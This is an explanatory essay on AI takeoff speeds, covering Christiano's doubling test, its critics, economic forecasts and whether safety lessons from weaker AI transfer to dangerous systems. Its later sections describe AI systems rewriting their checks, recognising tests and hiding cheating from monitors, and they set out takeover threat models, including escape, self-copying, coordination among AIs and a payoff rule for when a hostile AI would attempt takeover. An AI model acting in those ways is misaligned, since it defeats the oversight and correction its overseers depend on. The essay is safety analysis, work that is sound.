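# Dangerous AI in a World Already Changed by Weaker AI

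## The claim that weaker AI will change the world first

Researchers who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how likely an AI system is to cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. They also disagree about what the rest of the world will look like when the first system capable of causing one starts running.

The same AI system could arrive in two different worlds. The first resembles the world of 2018. AI ranks search results and translates web pages, people do nearly all the research and office work, and most legislators have never voted on anything related to AI. One developer then switches on a system far more capable than any before it. In the second world, AI already does much of the research and office work. Several firms run systems almost as capable as the new one, voters have strong opinions about them, and governments have regulated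 them for some years, well or badly.

The contrast comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who published the essay "Takeoff speeds" in February 2018. Christiano thought that many colleagues were planning for the first world, one just like their own except that somebody was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage (a position from which an AI, or a group of AIs, would succeed in taking over if it tried). He expected the second world, already changed by weaker AI. Much of the later debate has been about whether that forecast is right. If it is, the next question is whether the second world would handle the dangerous system better or worse than the first.

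### What "slow" means

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to far exceeding human abilities. AI Impacts, a research group, describes it as AI's change from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one.

People usually call takeoffs slow or fast, but they define these words differently, which has caused confusion. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined them by the time it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence: decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. Christiano defined them by economic growth. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare the two definitions in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* and observe that Christiano's "slow" takeoff is still extremely rapid by historical standards.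 If it took a few years, it would probably count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

A takeoff can be continuous and still be fast. In a continuous takeoff, capability makes no large sudden jumps, so each system is only somewhat better than the one before. Suppose the first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10³³ arithmetic operations to train, and an AI far beyond human ability takes 10³⁴, a little more than three times as many. If developers triple the size of their largest training runs every year, about thirteen months separate the two systems. Developers could train any number of intermediate systems in that time, and nobody would see a jump. A takeoff could also be discontinuous but slow, with a sudden advance followed by decades of small gains.

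A continuous takeoff might even be faster than a sudden one. Raemon (2024) explained why in a LessWrong post, *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. When progress is smooth, each generation of AI helps to build the next, whereas in a sudden takeoff developers apply AI seriously to AI research only towards the end. Raemon held this view only weakly, but objected strongly to the word "slow" because policymakers who hear it will predictably think they have more time.

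Ajeya Cotra argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that even a slow takeoff could be short. She imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology barely changes, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive within months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI cannot start the loop of improving itself until machines also do the physical work behind AI, so the change is more gradual and people see signs of it in the physical world earlier. Even so, the world becomes unrecognisable within a few years of science being automated. Cotra suspects that most people who are relaxed about the risk hold neither view, and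 instead expect automated science to speed research up modestly, or just to keep it from stagnating, with no takeoff.

### Christiano's argument

The 2018 essay argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one. The weaker AI would already transform the world, bringing economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the stronger one would. So the transformation starts before the incredibly intelligent AI exists. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) quote both premises in a long, mostly hostile commentary on the essay, followed by a conversation between the two.

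The first premise is based on the observation that people usually build cruder versions of a technology first, because those are easier to make. Christiano thought the historical record supported this very well, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's summary of the dispute on his blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the pattern with British economic output. On a graph covering several centuries, even the Industrial Revolution looks like part of a smooth curve.

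The second premise needs more support, since a crude version of something can be worthless. Christiano answered that developers want their systems to be useful and will keep adjusting them until they are. If a simple change would make a mediocre system far more valuable, someone will make that change early, leaving little untapped potential for a later system to release all at once.

Christiano applied the same reasoning even to an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid AI progress caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. Systems that are mediocre at improving themselves should arrive before systems that excel at it. Sarma and colleagues describe the sequence that people who expect a gradual takeoff have in mind, in which AI speeds up AI development slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, with visible effects at each stage. On this account an explosion can still happen, but it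 begins after weaker systems have already been speeding up research for some time.

The argument requires people outside the laboratories to use the weaker systems, which continuous progress alone does not guarantee. Capability can rise without any jumps while a developer keeps its best models in-house and uses them to build better ones. The economy would then look much as it did before, and, as Sarma and colleagues point out, outsiders would have little idea how far capability had advanced. People who expect a gradual takeoff generally assume that use follows closely behind capability, while those who expect a rapid one think it could lag far behind.

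Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden takeoff, denies that nearly the same technology must have nearly the same effects, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo doubts that economic output is the right thing to watch. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten.

### The doubling test

Christiano made the forecast falsifiable by predicting that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which this happens. The essay also predicts that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year one.

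If output grows at a steady annual rate *g* and doubles every *n* years, then (1 + *g*)ⁿ = 2, so *g* = 2^(1/*n*) − 1.

| Output doubles in | Steady growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly the present pace) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Under this test, the world economy would therefore grow at about 19% a year for four years before any year of 100% growth. At today's pace, that much growth would take a quarter of a century.

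The word "complete" in Christiano's definition means that the four-year doubling must finish before the one-year doubling starts. Without it, almost any path would count as slow, because the four years ending with a one-year doubling also contain a doubling, even if output had grown by only 3% a year until then. Takeoff is slow if output grows by 10%, 15%, 22% and 32% in successive years, which doubles it, and then by 100% the next year. It is fast if the year of 100% growth follows four years of 3% growth, which add only about 13%. Christiano describes the fast case as growth going from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%.

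Christiano chose output because it is a reasonable indicator of other large effects, such as military advantage. His rough guess was that AI good enough to produce growth of perhaps 50% a year would come years, rather than months or decades, before AI good enough to produce 100%.

AI Impacts applied a general form of the test to the history of world output, looking for times when output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. Only two periods appear to qualify, one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and, most likely, one between 10,000 and 4,000 BC. A slower doubling preceded every later acceleration, including the Industrial Revolution. The record therefore gives Christiano's pattern some support, but estimates for the early periods are rough. It is also limited evidence about an economy in which machines do the research, because human labour drove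 all of these transitions.

The test also does not measure safety. Output could double in four years, as Christiano expected, and a catastrophe could still follow in the fifth year.

### A few years to respond

Christiano saw some good news in a slow takeoff. Well before AI could destroy the world, it would become obvious that AI was going to transform it. Researchers would have some time to try different approaches to safety, and policymakers would have time to understand what was happening and react.

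Christiano then substantially qualified this. He wrote that the whole process would last only a few years, in a world that was changing very quickly, and that "we could easily drop the ball unless we prepare in advance". He claimed that weaker AI would provide an opportunity that people might not use.

Dangerous AI is AI able to cause a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, if it tried or if people used it to do so. The definition is about ability, so a dangerous system that is handled carefully might never hurt anyone. Weaker AI is all AI that comes before dangerous AI, including the systems in use in 2026. Response capacity is a society's ability to notice a danger from AI, decide what to do and carry it out before the point of no return, after which nobody can prevent the catastrophe. That point may pass well before the catastrophe itself, perhaps without anyone noticing.

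Suppose, for example, that a widely used AI model has learned to hide some of its abilities from the people who test it. Noticing the danger requires a tester to catch the model hiding them, and people with authority to believe the tester. Deciding what to do requires a board or a regulator to settle on a measure, such as withdrawing the model, over the objections of everyone who would lose by it. Acting requires engineers to find and shut down the copies, hospitals and banks to manage without them, and other developers to refrain from releasing the same kind of model a month later. A country could be very good at noticing danger but very bad at deciding what to do, and so see the danger coming without settling on a response.

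### Two inferences from the same forecast

Optimists infer that years of weaker AI would leave the world better prepared. Researchers could test how systems slightly below human ability fail, and governments would have reason and time to get involved. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, this means nobody has to get every single thing right in advance. Researchers and governments would also have capable AI to help them.

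Pessimists infer that the same years would weaken the capacity to respond, or be too few for a response. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses", his term for AI with the abilities of a population of leading experts. Anton Leicht warns in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* that once companies can deploy human-level AI agents as remote workers, the resulting disruption, starting with the loss of many white-collar jobs, could make most sound and forward-looking policy unlikely.

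The two camps can agree about the growth curve and still disagree about all of this, because the answer depends on how weaker AI affects the people and institutions that would have to respond. Work on weaker systems might teach researchers how dangerous ones will behave, or it might teach them things that stop being true at the critical moment. A harmful incident short of catastrophe might frighten governments and companies into acting, while daily use without serious harm might make people careless. AI might take over much of the work of making its successors safe, and it will affect what the public knows and whether people can still agree on basic facts. Faster change leaves less time for every step of a response. Courts, regulators and legislatures may be overwhelmed, and firms and ministries that have come to depend on AI will find it hard to restrict. Governments and developers may be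 able to influence the order of these events. But the world gets practice from any of this only if large changes arrive before dangerous AI, which is the part of Christiano's forecast that critics attack first.

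## Whether large changes will come before dangerous AI

A new AI capability can change the world in two ways. Firms, hospitals, schools and private users can adopt it, which changes their work (the adoption route). The developer can also use it in its own research to help produce the next model (the laboratory route).

AI developers can put a new model to work faster than most other firms can. Suppose a developer trains a model that can do a week of skilled programming without help. A bank that wants to use it has to connect it to thirty-year-old software, satisfy its lawyers about customer data, decide who is responsible for the model's mistakes and persuade its staff to hand work over. Thousands of firms have to do something similar before national output changes noticeably. The developer's own engineers can give the model programming work the same afternoon, because they know its weaknesses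 and don't need a regulator's approval. That work speeds up their experiments and helps them build a successor sooner. If the successor is a better researcher, the next round may go faster still. After a few rounds, the developer could have a dangerous system while the bank is still negotiating over the first model.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects something like this. It thinks the adopters that matter most are AI laboratories, governments and the military. Laboratories are lightly regulated and very good at using AI, so they face few of the obstacles that slow a bank's adoption of AI.

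Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, thinks it is entirely possible that automated AI research will greatly speed up progress in AI capabilities while most of the public and most policymakers pay no attention, at least early on. He predicts in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that pundits would take the lack of visible change as proof that the companies had been exaggerating.

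Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, denies that the laboratory route leads that far. He argues that models become good at what they can practise. The internet holds billions of lines of code for them to learn programming from, but for most other jobs it holds only descriptions and advice. This is why Anthropic's model Claude can write well about the board game Dominion without being much good at playing it. More efficient learning does not help when the relevant data do not exist. Simulation does not help much either, because a laboratory cut off from the real task cannot tell whether its models are improving at it. Even in software, Reed notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one standard test. Some information, such as what customers or voters will put up with, does not exist until somebody tries something on them.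 If Reed is right, AI has to work throughout the economy before it can outdo people at most economic work, so large changes will come before dangerous AI.

This argument is persuasive about running a company or winning an election, but less so about danger, because a system can be dangerous without having every human skill. Programming, AI research and much of hacking happen on computers, where a model can make a huge number of practice attempts, often with immediate feedback on whether they succeeded.

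### An economy that only just passes the test

Even the adoption route could give less notice than "slow" suggests. Christiano showed why in a comment on the LessWrong post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, using a deliberately simple economy in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year.

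| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output first doubles within a single year when AI output goes from 100 to 300. Over the four years before that, the total rose from 101 to 200, just short of doubling. But if human output had been growing at an ordinary 3% a year, it would have started at about 89 instead of 100, and the total would have more than doubled. With that growth included, this narrowly counts as a slow takeoff.

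A small change in the growth rate can determine whether the takeoff is fast or slow. If AI output multiplies by *r* each year and human output stays at 100, the one-year doubling begins when AI output reaches 100/(*r* − 2). With *r* = 4, that is 50, for a total of 150. The total was about 100 four years earlier, so it has grown by only half, and the takeoff is fast. With *r* = 2.5, the doubling begins at a total of 300, almost three times the figure four years earlier, and the takeoff is clearly slow. In this simple economy, the speed of takeoff depends almost entirely on whether AI output grows by more or less than a factor of three each year.

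In the table's version, people would see little unusual until about three years before the doubling began. AI makes up about 1% of the economy at the start.

In the comment, Christiano raised his odds of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Almost all of that probability was now on worlds close to the boundary, like the one above, and his odds of a truly abrupt jump had fallen below 10%. He expected several things to slow the real economy down relative to the simple one. People and AI make each other more productive, new computers and factories take time to build, and doubling the number of researchers does not double research output.

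He expected faster progress mainly because developers could use AI for AI research. If they put half of all AI labour into that research, progress would accelerate once AI could do the work of millions of people, whereas matching everyone in the economy would require AI to do the work of billions. Another participant in the discussion thought that people would add a negligible amount to AI's output, which would remove the most important factor slowing progress in Christiano's account.

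Christiano thought the biggest open question was how much revenue AI would generate before it became transformative. If revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars first, he considered a slow takeoff very likely. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the revenue of the leading AI companies at around $20 billion in late 2025, growing about 4.1-fold a year. That growth rate is above the threshold of three, but revenue is only a rough proxy for output, and every earlier industry that grew this fast eventually levelled off.

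### How long the gap might last

In 2023 Tom Davidson, working for the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated the length of takeoff, which he measured from when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to when it could do all of them. His median estimate was about three years. He gave a 10% chance that it would take less than three months and an 80% chance that it would take less than ten years.

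Davidson based the estimate on how much more effective compute the final system would need and how fast effective compute would grow. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. He guessed that the final system would need about 10,000 times as much of it as the system that could do 20% of tasks. He expected it to grow at least fivefold each year during takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold, because spending would rise and AI would be doing part of the research. Closing the gap would take a little under six years at the slower rate and two years at the faster one.

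Davidson also distinguished what AI could do from what people would use it for. If AI systems reliably did what their developers intended, he expected their use to take about ten years to spread from 20% of tasks to more than 95%, lagging well behind their capabilities. Still, he gave only about a 15% chance that AI able to disempower humanity would arrive before AI was adding $3 trillion a year to the world economy. This estimate supports Christiano's view that weaker AI will have changed the world before dangerous AI arrives, but Davidson called the number especially shaky and based it partly on his belief that AI able to do all cognitive tasks was unlikely to exist by 2030.

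Recent evidence weakens the case that large changes will come before dangerous AI. Davidson's model, with his own settings, originally predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, in 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that newer data on computing and algorithms move that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. In Davidson's model, takeoff is also shorter if AGI is easier to reach. When he assumed that AGI needed far less computation than his central guess, his probability of a takeoff lasting under a year rose from about 25% to about 40%.

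The AI Futures Project's model starts later, when an AI can replace a developer's entire programming staff, and ends at superintelligence. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance that this takes less than a year and a 60% chance that it takes less than three. The start and end points differ from Davidson's, so the two figures are not directly comparable. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group has since added the time it takes to train new models during takeoff to its model, and now forecasts somewhat slower progress after that point.

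All of these numbers are uncertain. A researcher at METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, complained that changing one uncertain parameter could shift the AI Futures Project's date for automated programming from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) therefore used 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures model's 33, and made deliberately cautious assumptions. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research was still late 2032. In most of its simulations, research output was 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, about double the previous estimate.

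The newer forecasting models track what happens inside an AI lab. They include much less about how far the rest of the economy will have changed by the time dangerous AI arrives. The earlier they date its arrival, the less time there is for weaker AI to cause large changes through adoption.

### Danger before growth

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo thinks that economic growth is the wrong thing to watch. Kokotajlo points out that growth speeds up some time after AI acquires one set of abilities, and the point of no return comes some time after it acquires another. Anyone who expects the two events to arrive together has to show that the abilities are closely related and that the delays are similar. Kokotajlo sees no good reason to believe either, and considers it quite likely that the point of no return will come years before growth speeds up.

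AI could become dangerous before it changes the economy much, simply because of its cost. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction might pay for it as an adviser and come to depend on it. Rival powers might also keep their best systems off the market, so that the economy never benefits from them. And an AI with hostile aims might only have to persuade powerful people, not defeat an army. It could convince them that the method used to make it safe had worked and that anyone asking for more safeguards was too anxious, as many respected humans would probably already be saying.

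Kokotajlo cites European conquest as a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, and people elsewhere could do little to reverse it. Yet world output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity, and growth did not really pick up until about 1850. Kokotajlo warns against leaning on one analogy. The conquest also shows that growth can stay flat while other evidence of danger is plentiful, as it was for the Aztecs.

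Kokotajlo therefore wants to define takeoff speed by conditions before the first possible point of no return. By this definition, takeoff is slow to the extent that there have been warning shots (alarming incidents, short of catastrophe, that show a larger danger is real), many people are worried, the important AI systems differ from one another, several projects are near the front of AI development, and the world has become strange.

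Two of his scenarios show how poorly the doubling test can work as a substitute. In one, new products take years to spread. By the time anyone builds a dangerous AI, weaker systems have made fortunes and caused frightening accidents, and everyone is alarmed. But the point of no return passes before economic growth speeds up, and growth then jumps from 3% to 300%. This counts as fast under the doubling test, although people had plenty of warning. In the other, a government and a technology company pool the country's computing power and build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It uses persuasion to overcome its critics almost at once, but costs too much to change the economy for years. Output later doubles in four years before it doubles in one, so this counts as slow even though nobody had any practice.

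Yudkowsky's central forecast in 2021 was that the economy would grow around 5% a year until everybody dies within seconds, so statisticians would never record a year of 30% growth. He thinks a technology's precursors often contain most of its ideas but have almost none of its effects. For example, the prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first successful aircraft were not aircraft that flew 80% slower. He also thinks institutions hold back AI's contributions. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the time goes on procedure, so an AI that designs one in an hour would change very little. Only an AI that could manipulate or bypass officials would get past that obstacle, and such an AI would already be dangerous.

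Christiano answered that developers, unlike evolution, are trying to make their systems useful at every stage. Events since 2021 support him on that point, as hundreds of millions of people use weaker AI and companies earn billions from it. But Yudkowsky's claim about growth has not failed, because growth has not accelerated on the scale of Christiano's test.

### How fast people adopt AI

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI will be adopted slowly. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term allows for large effects. They argue that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its use, so even unlimited progress in the laboratory would change society only as fast as people and organisations could absorb it.

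Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse. Most still relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. One reason is that complicated models fail in ways that testing does not reveal. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could not safely let them learn by crashing. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was less than one percentage point.

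The AI Futures Project replied that this argument relied on the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. In one study, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having any say, even though hospitals may have rejected sepsis predictors. In a survey of government employees, 51% used AI daily or several times a week. The AI Futures Project also argued that two decades of work on self-driving cars might show only how inefficiently those systems learned. Teenagers learn to drive within months, so later systems might need far less real-world experience.

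Each side is right about the evidence it chose. Organisations that are liable for mistakes adopt AI slowly, while a doctor can open ChatGPT in a browser without asking permission. But a doctor who asks ChatGPT for a second opinion has not changed how the hospital works, and most of the AI Futures Project's figures count people who use AI at all rather than work that AI has taken over. The project's better argument is that slow adoption by hospitals may not matter, because if the laboratory route works, only the laboratory has to adopt AI quickly.

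The two groups turned out to agree about more than their readers expected. In a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025, both said that AI would be a normal technology until what they called strong AGI, systems that can learn, adapt and work together at least as well as the best humans. Both thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that in early 2029 the world would probably still look basically like today's, with humans doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science on its own. (The *AI 2027* forecasters agreed to this only barely, and added that things might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI.)

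This agreement is bad news for anyone hoping for years of practice. *AI 2027* predicts that AI far more capable than people will come soon after a period of only modest economic change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to change gradually over decades, which would leave plenty of time to learn. Neither group predicted Christiano's combination, in which weaker AI transforms the economy and dangerous AI follows a few years later.

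Both sides have revised their positions a little. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended the normal-technology view "unless and until there is some future discontinuity such as through recursive self-improvement", meaning unless the laboratory route works. In November Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation to study what slows AI's effects. They call advanced AI transformative and expect a turbulent period, but still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than capabilities will.

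### The position in late 2026

In an exchange on LessWrong about eight years after Christiano's essay, one participant argued that takeoff had not started, because no doubling was under way and AI had no discernible effect on world output. Another replied that it had started, because systems better than most people in some areas were already speeding up programming and mathematics, though far more unevenly than the early theorists had imagined. The first answered that Christiano would have called a takeoff fast if it began in a world this little changed. In a separate discussion, another forum member offered to bet at two to one that Christiano's central predictions would fail.

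Some arithmetic supports the bet, at least for anyone who expects dangerous AI soon. Suppose AI doubles world output in the single year 2030. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would require output to have already doubled over the four years from 2026 to 2029. If the economy grows at its usual 2.8% or so in 2026, it would have to grow by about 25% in each of the other three years, starting in 2027.

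Mathematics is close to an ideal case among the fields AI is already speeding up, because a computer can check a proof, nobody has to approve one in advance, and a mistake doesn't harm patients as it can in medicine.

AI laboratories have changed too. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them about four times as fast at coding, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. They probably overestimated the effect, and Kokotajlo's estimate was about two times. A study by METR found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Coding is only one part of AI research, so research as a whole will have sped up by less. Still, the laboratory route would begin with a growing speed-up inside a developer.

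Ordinary work seems to have changed much less. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that generative AI had reached almost 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, and that 88% of organisations used AI. Neither number measures how much work AI does. The August 2024 survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite comes closer to measuring this, and found that workers used AI for at most 3.5% of working hours.

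The effect on growth is harder to measure. The productivity estimate from that survey is old, and the systems' abilities and number of users have grown considerably since. But the estimated gain was under one percentage point, while Christiano's test requires output to grow by about 19% a year for four years.

Whether AI has changed a domain seems to depend on how easily someone can check the result. Redwood Research found AI doing enormous programming jobs when the outcome was easy to verify. AI does worse at work that involves staff, suppliers and officials. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes attempts to measure the difference, including a real café and a shop with AI managers, and lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. If the gap persists, AI research itself may be too messy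 to automate fully, which would give weaker AI time to change the world through adoption before dangerous AI arrives.

The main disagreement is therefore about how much time is left. Lifland's median for strong AGI was 2035 when he signed the joint statement. In November, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* (2026) that superhuman AI researchers, or even AIs capable of overthrowing governments, might or might not arrive within a year if trends continued, and that Christiano had gone on a podcast to warn about it. If nearly a decade remains, banks and ministries could go through several generations of weaker AI before encountering a dangerous one. Dangerous AI that came within a year would arrive in a world much like that of late 2026, where AI is speeding up programming and mathematics but world output has not visibly accelerated.

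## Whether lessons from weaker systems hold for dangerous ones

The period of weaker AI, however long it lasts, lets researchers practice on systems that cannot destroy them. This practice is useful only if what they learn about one system remains true of a more capable one.

Suppose a coding assistant sometimes gets a faulty program through its checks by rewriting the checks. To learn from this, somebody first has to notice it. An engineer then has to find the cause, which might be that training rewarded the assistant whenever the checks passed, no matter how. The developer has to change the training so that the cheating stops. The change also has to keep working on the next model, which is a better programmer and may cheat in ways its developers have never seen.

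Greater capability can make any step of this process fail, including the first, noticing the fault. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superhuman AI to kill everyone unless governments intervene, argues in *The Problem* (2025) that many of the problems of aligning a superintelligence (giving it the aims its developers intend) do not arise in systems too weak to be dangerous. A capable model may also recognise a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had to choose between a coding style that users preferred and one that an automatic grader preferred. The model treated the choice as a test and chose the style that users preferred.

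Even when people see a fault, they may not find its cause. Developers train neural networks rather than writing them line by line, and MIRI notes that engineers can't say why a modern model makes a particular choice. A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals the cause, but not always. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic result on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

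A fix can also remove a symptom without removing its cause. If developers penalise a model for writing about cheating, it may learn to cheat without writing about it. They may not realise that it still cheats, because it now passes the test that exposed the problem.

Even a sound fix may not work on the next system. Developers may train that system by a different method, and it will be able to do things the earlier one couldn't. A model that has learned not to rewrite checks might still break into the computer that runs them, if it is the first model able to do so. Most of the disagreement about gradual change is about whether fixes will keep working on later systems.

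### First critical tries

People who worry about AI often say that humanity has to get alignment right on the "first critical try" and cannot learn from failure. Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, points out that parts of this claim are true of almost everything. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, since the water might contain a deadly poison and the drinker could not learn from the mistake. Nobody worries, because the water is almost certainly fine. Humanity cannot learn from any existential catastrophe, so this is cause for alarm only if there are also grounds to think that failure is reasonably likely.

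People can also learn from failures they survive. For example, they might catch an AI in a failed takeover attempt and study it. People also sometimes do complicated things correctly the first time. The engineers who landed astronauts on the Moon had no earlier crewed landing to learn from, but they had worked in safer settings that were similar enough to the real one. Two months before the landing, Apollo 10 rehearsed most of the mission and took its lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface.

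Carlsmith thinks a core part of the concern about AI is that there will be no equivalent of the rehearsal for the Moon landing, because no safer case will resemble the dangerous one closely enough. The Moon's gravity was the same in the rehearsal as in the landing, but an AI that can tell a rehearsal from the real thing might behave differently in each.

### Four types of decisive strategic advantage

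Carlsmith dates the first critical try to the moment when AI first gains a decisive strategic advantage. Before then, people are safe because AI can't defeat them, but afterwards they are safe only if it chooses not to. They may not know that the moment has come, and surviving it does not guarantee their safety later, because the next system may have the same advantage and different motives.

There are four ways in which AIs could have this advantage, and Carlsmith thinks some are much easier to prevent than others.

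| Type | What would have to happen for AI to take over | How people might prevent the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries, with no help from other AIs | Keep the rest of the world strong relative to every single AI |
| Coordination | Several AIs try together | Depend less on AIs to restrain other AIs, or keep them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Many AIs seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Very hard, because blocking coordination is not enough |
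| Long-term correlation | Many AIs seek power over a long period, without coordinating | Easier, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

The type matters because it determines how many real attempts people can survive and learn from. Suppose an AI escapes from its developer and starts copying itself onto servers in one country, and another AI independently does the same elsewhere. If the second escape comes six months after the first, people may have already shut down the first AI and closed the gap it used. If it comes only a few days later, they will still be dealing with the first. With a unilateral advantage, people have no second case to prepare for.

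Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI ever has a unilateral advantage. The obvious way to do this is to use other AIs for defence and supervision, since stopping a superintelligent hacker may require superintelligent security software, and supervising an AI whose behaviour no human understands may require another AI. But AIs that are each too weak to win alone may together be stronger than everyone else. Carlsmith sees some ways to reduce this problem, such as defensive tools that are not agents and technology whose properties humans can check. He still expects some group of AIs to gain a coordination advantage eventually if development continues unabated.

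AIs could also act at the same time without communicating. A war might make power easier to seize for all of them at once. One AI's visible attempt might do the same, or might convince others to act before people tighten security. In that case, the first attempt would trigger others before people could use what they learned from it to prepare.

### Before and after

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, center their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on a version of this problem. They argue that up to some point, AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, so people can learn from its failures. After that point, an AI that tried to kill everyone would succeed. Researchers therefore have to do their work before that point, and it has to hold afterward under conditions in which they could never test it.

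Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradual progress does not remove this gap, because even if capability rose in a thousand tiny steps, there would still be a first system with a real chance of winning. They compare the situation to testing a colleague, Bob, as the mock dictator of a town before making him the real dictator of a country. Bob knows that the townspeople can still throw him out, so his good behaviour is little evidence of what he would do with an army.

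Smooth progress could produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose an AI with hostile aims would gain *G* from a successful takeover and lose *L* if people caught it trying, and its chance of success is *p*. The attempt is worth making only if *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*). If *L* is four times *G*, the threshold is 80%. Successive generations with a 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success would make no attempt, and then one with an 85% chance would try and probably win. If *L* is only a quarter of *G*, the threshold falls to 20%. An AI that barely passed it would fail about four times in five, and a failed attempt would give people a serious warning.

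A hostile AI with a lot to lose would give less warning than one with little to lose. An AI that expects its developer to replace it within months might act despite poor odds because it won't get a better chance. This reasoning assumes that AI will have hostile aims and weigh its chances rationally, and both assumptions are disputed.

Soares had used human evolution as evidence in an earlier essay, *A central AI alignment problem*. Natural selection shaped people to pass on their genes, but once they became clever enough, they invented condoms. Whatever had kept their behaviour in line with that end stopped working when their abilities grew. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, points out that most people still want children, and that many want their own rather than a genetically superior donor's. Evolution is one example, and it seems to support both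 sides about equally.

A review in Lawfare, a site about law and national security, calls the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

### Barak's answer

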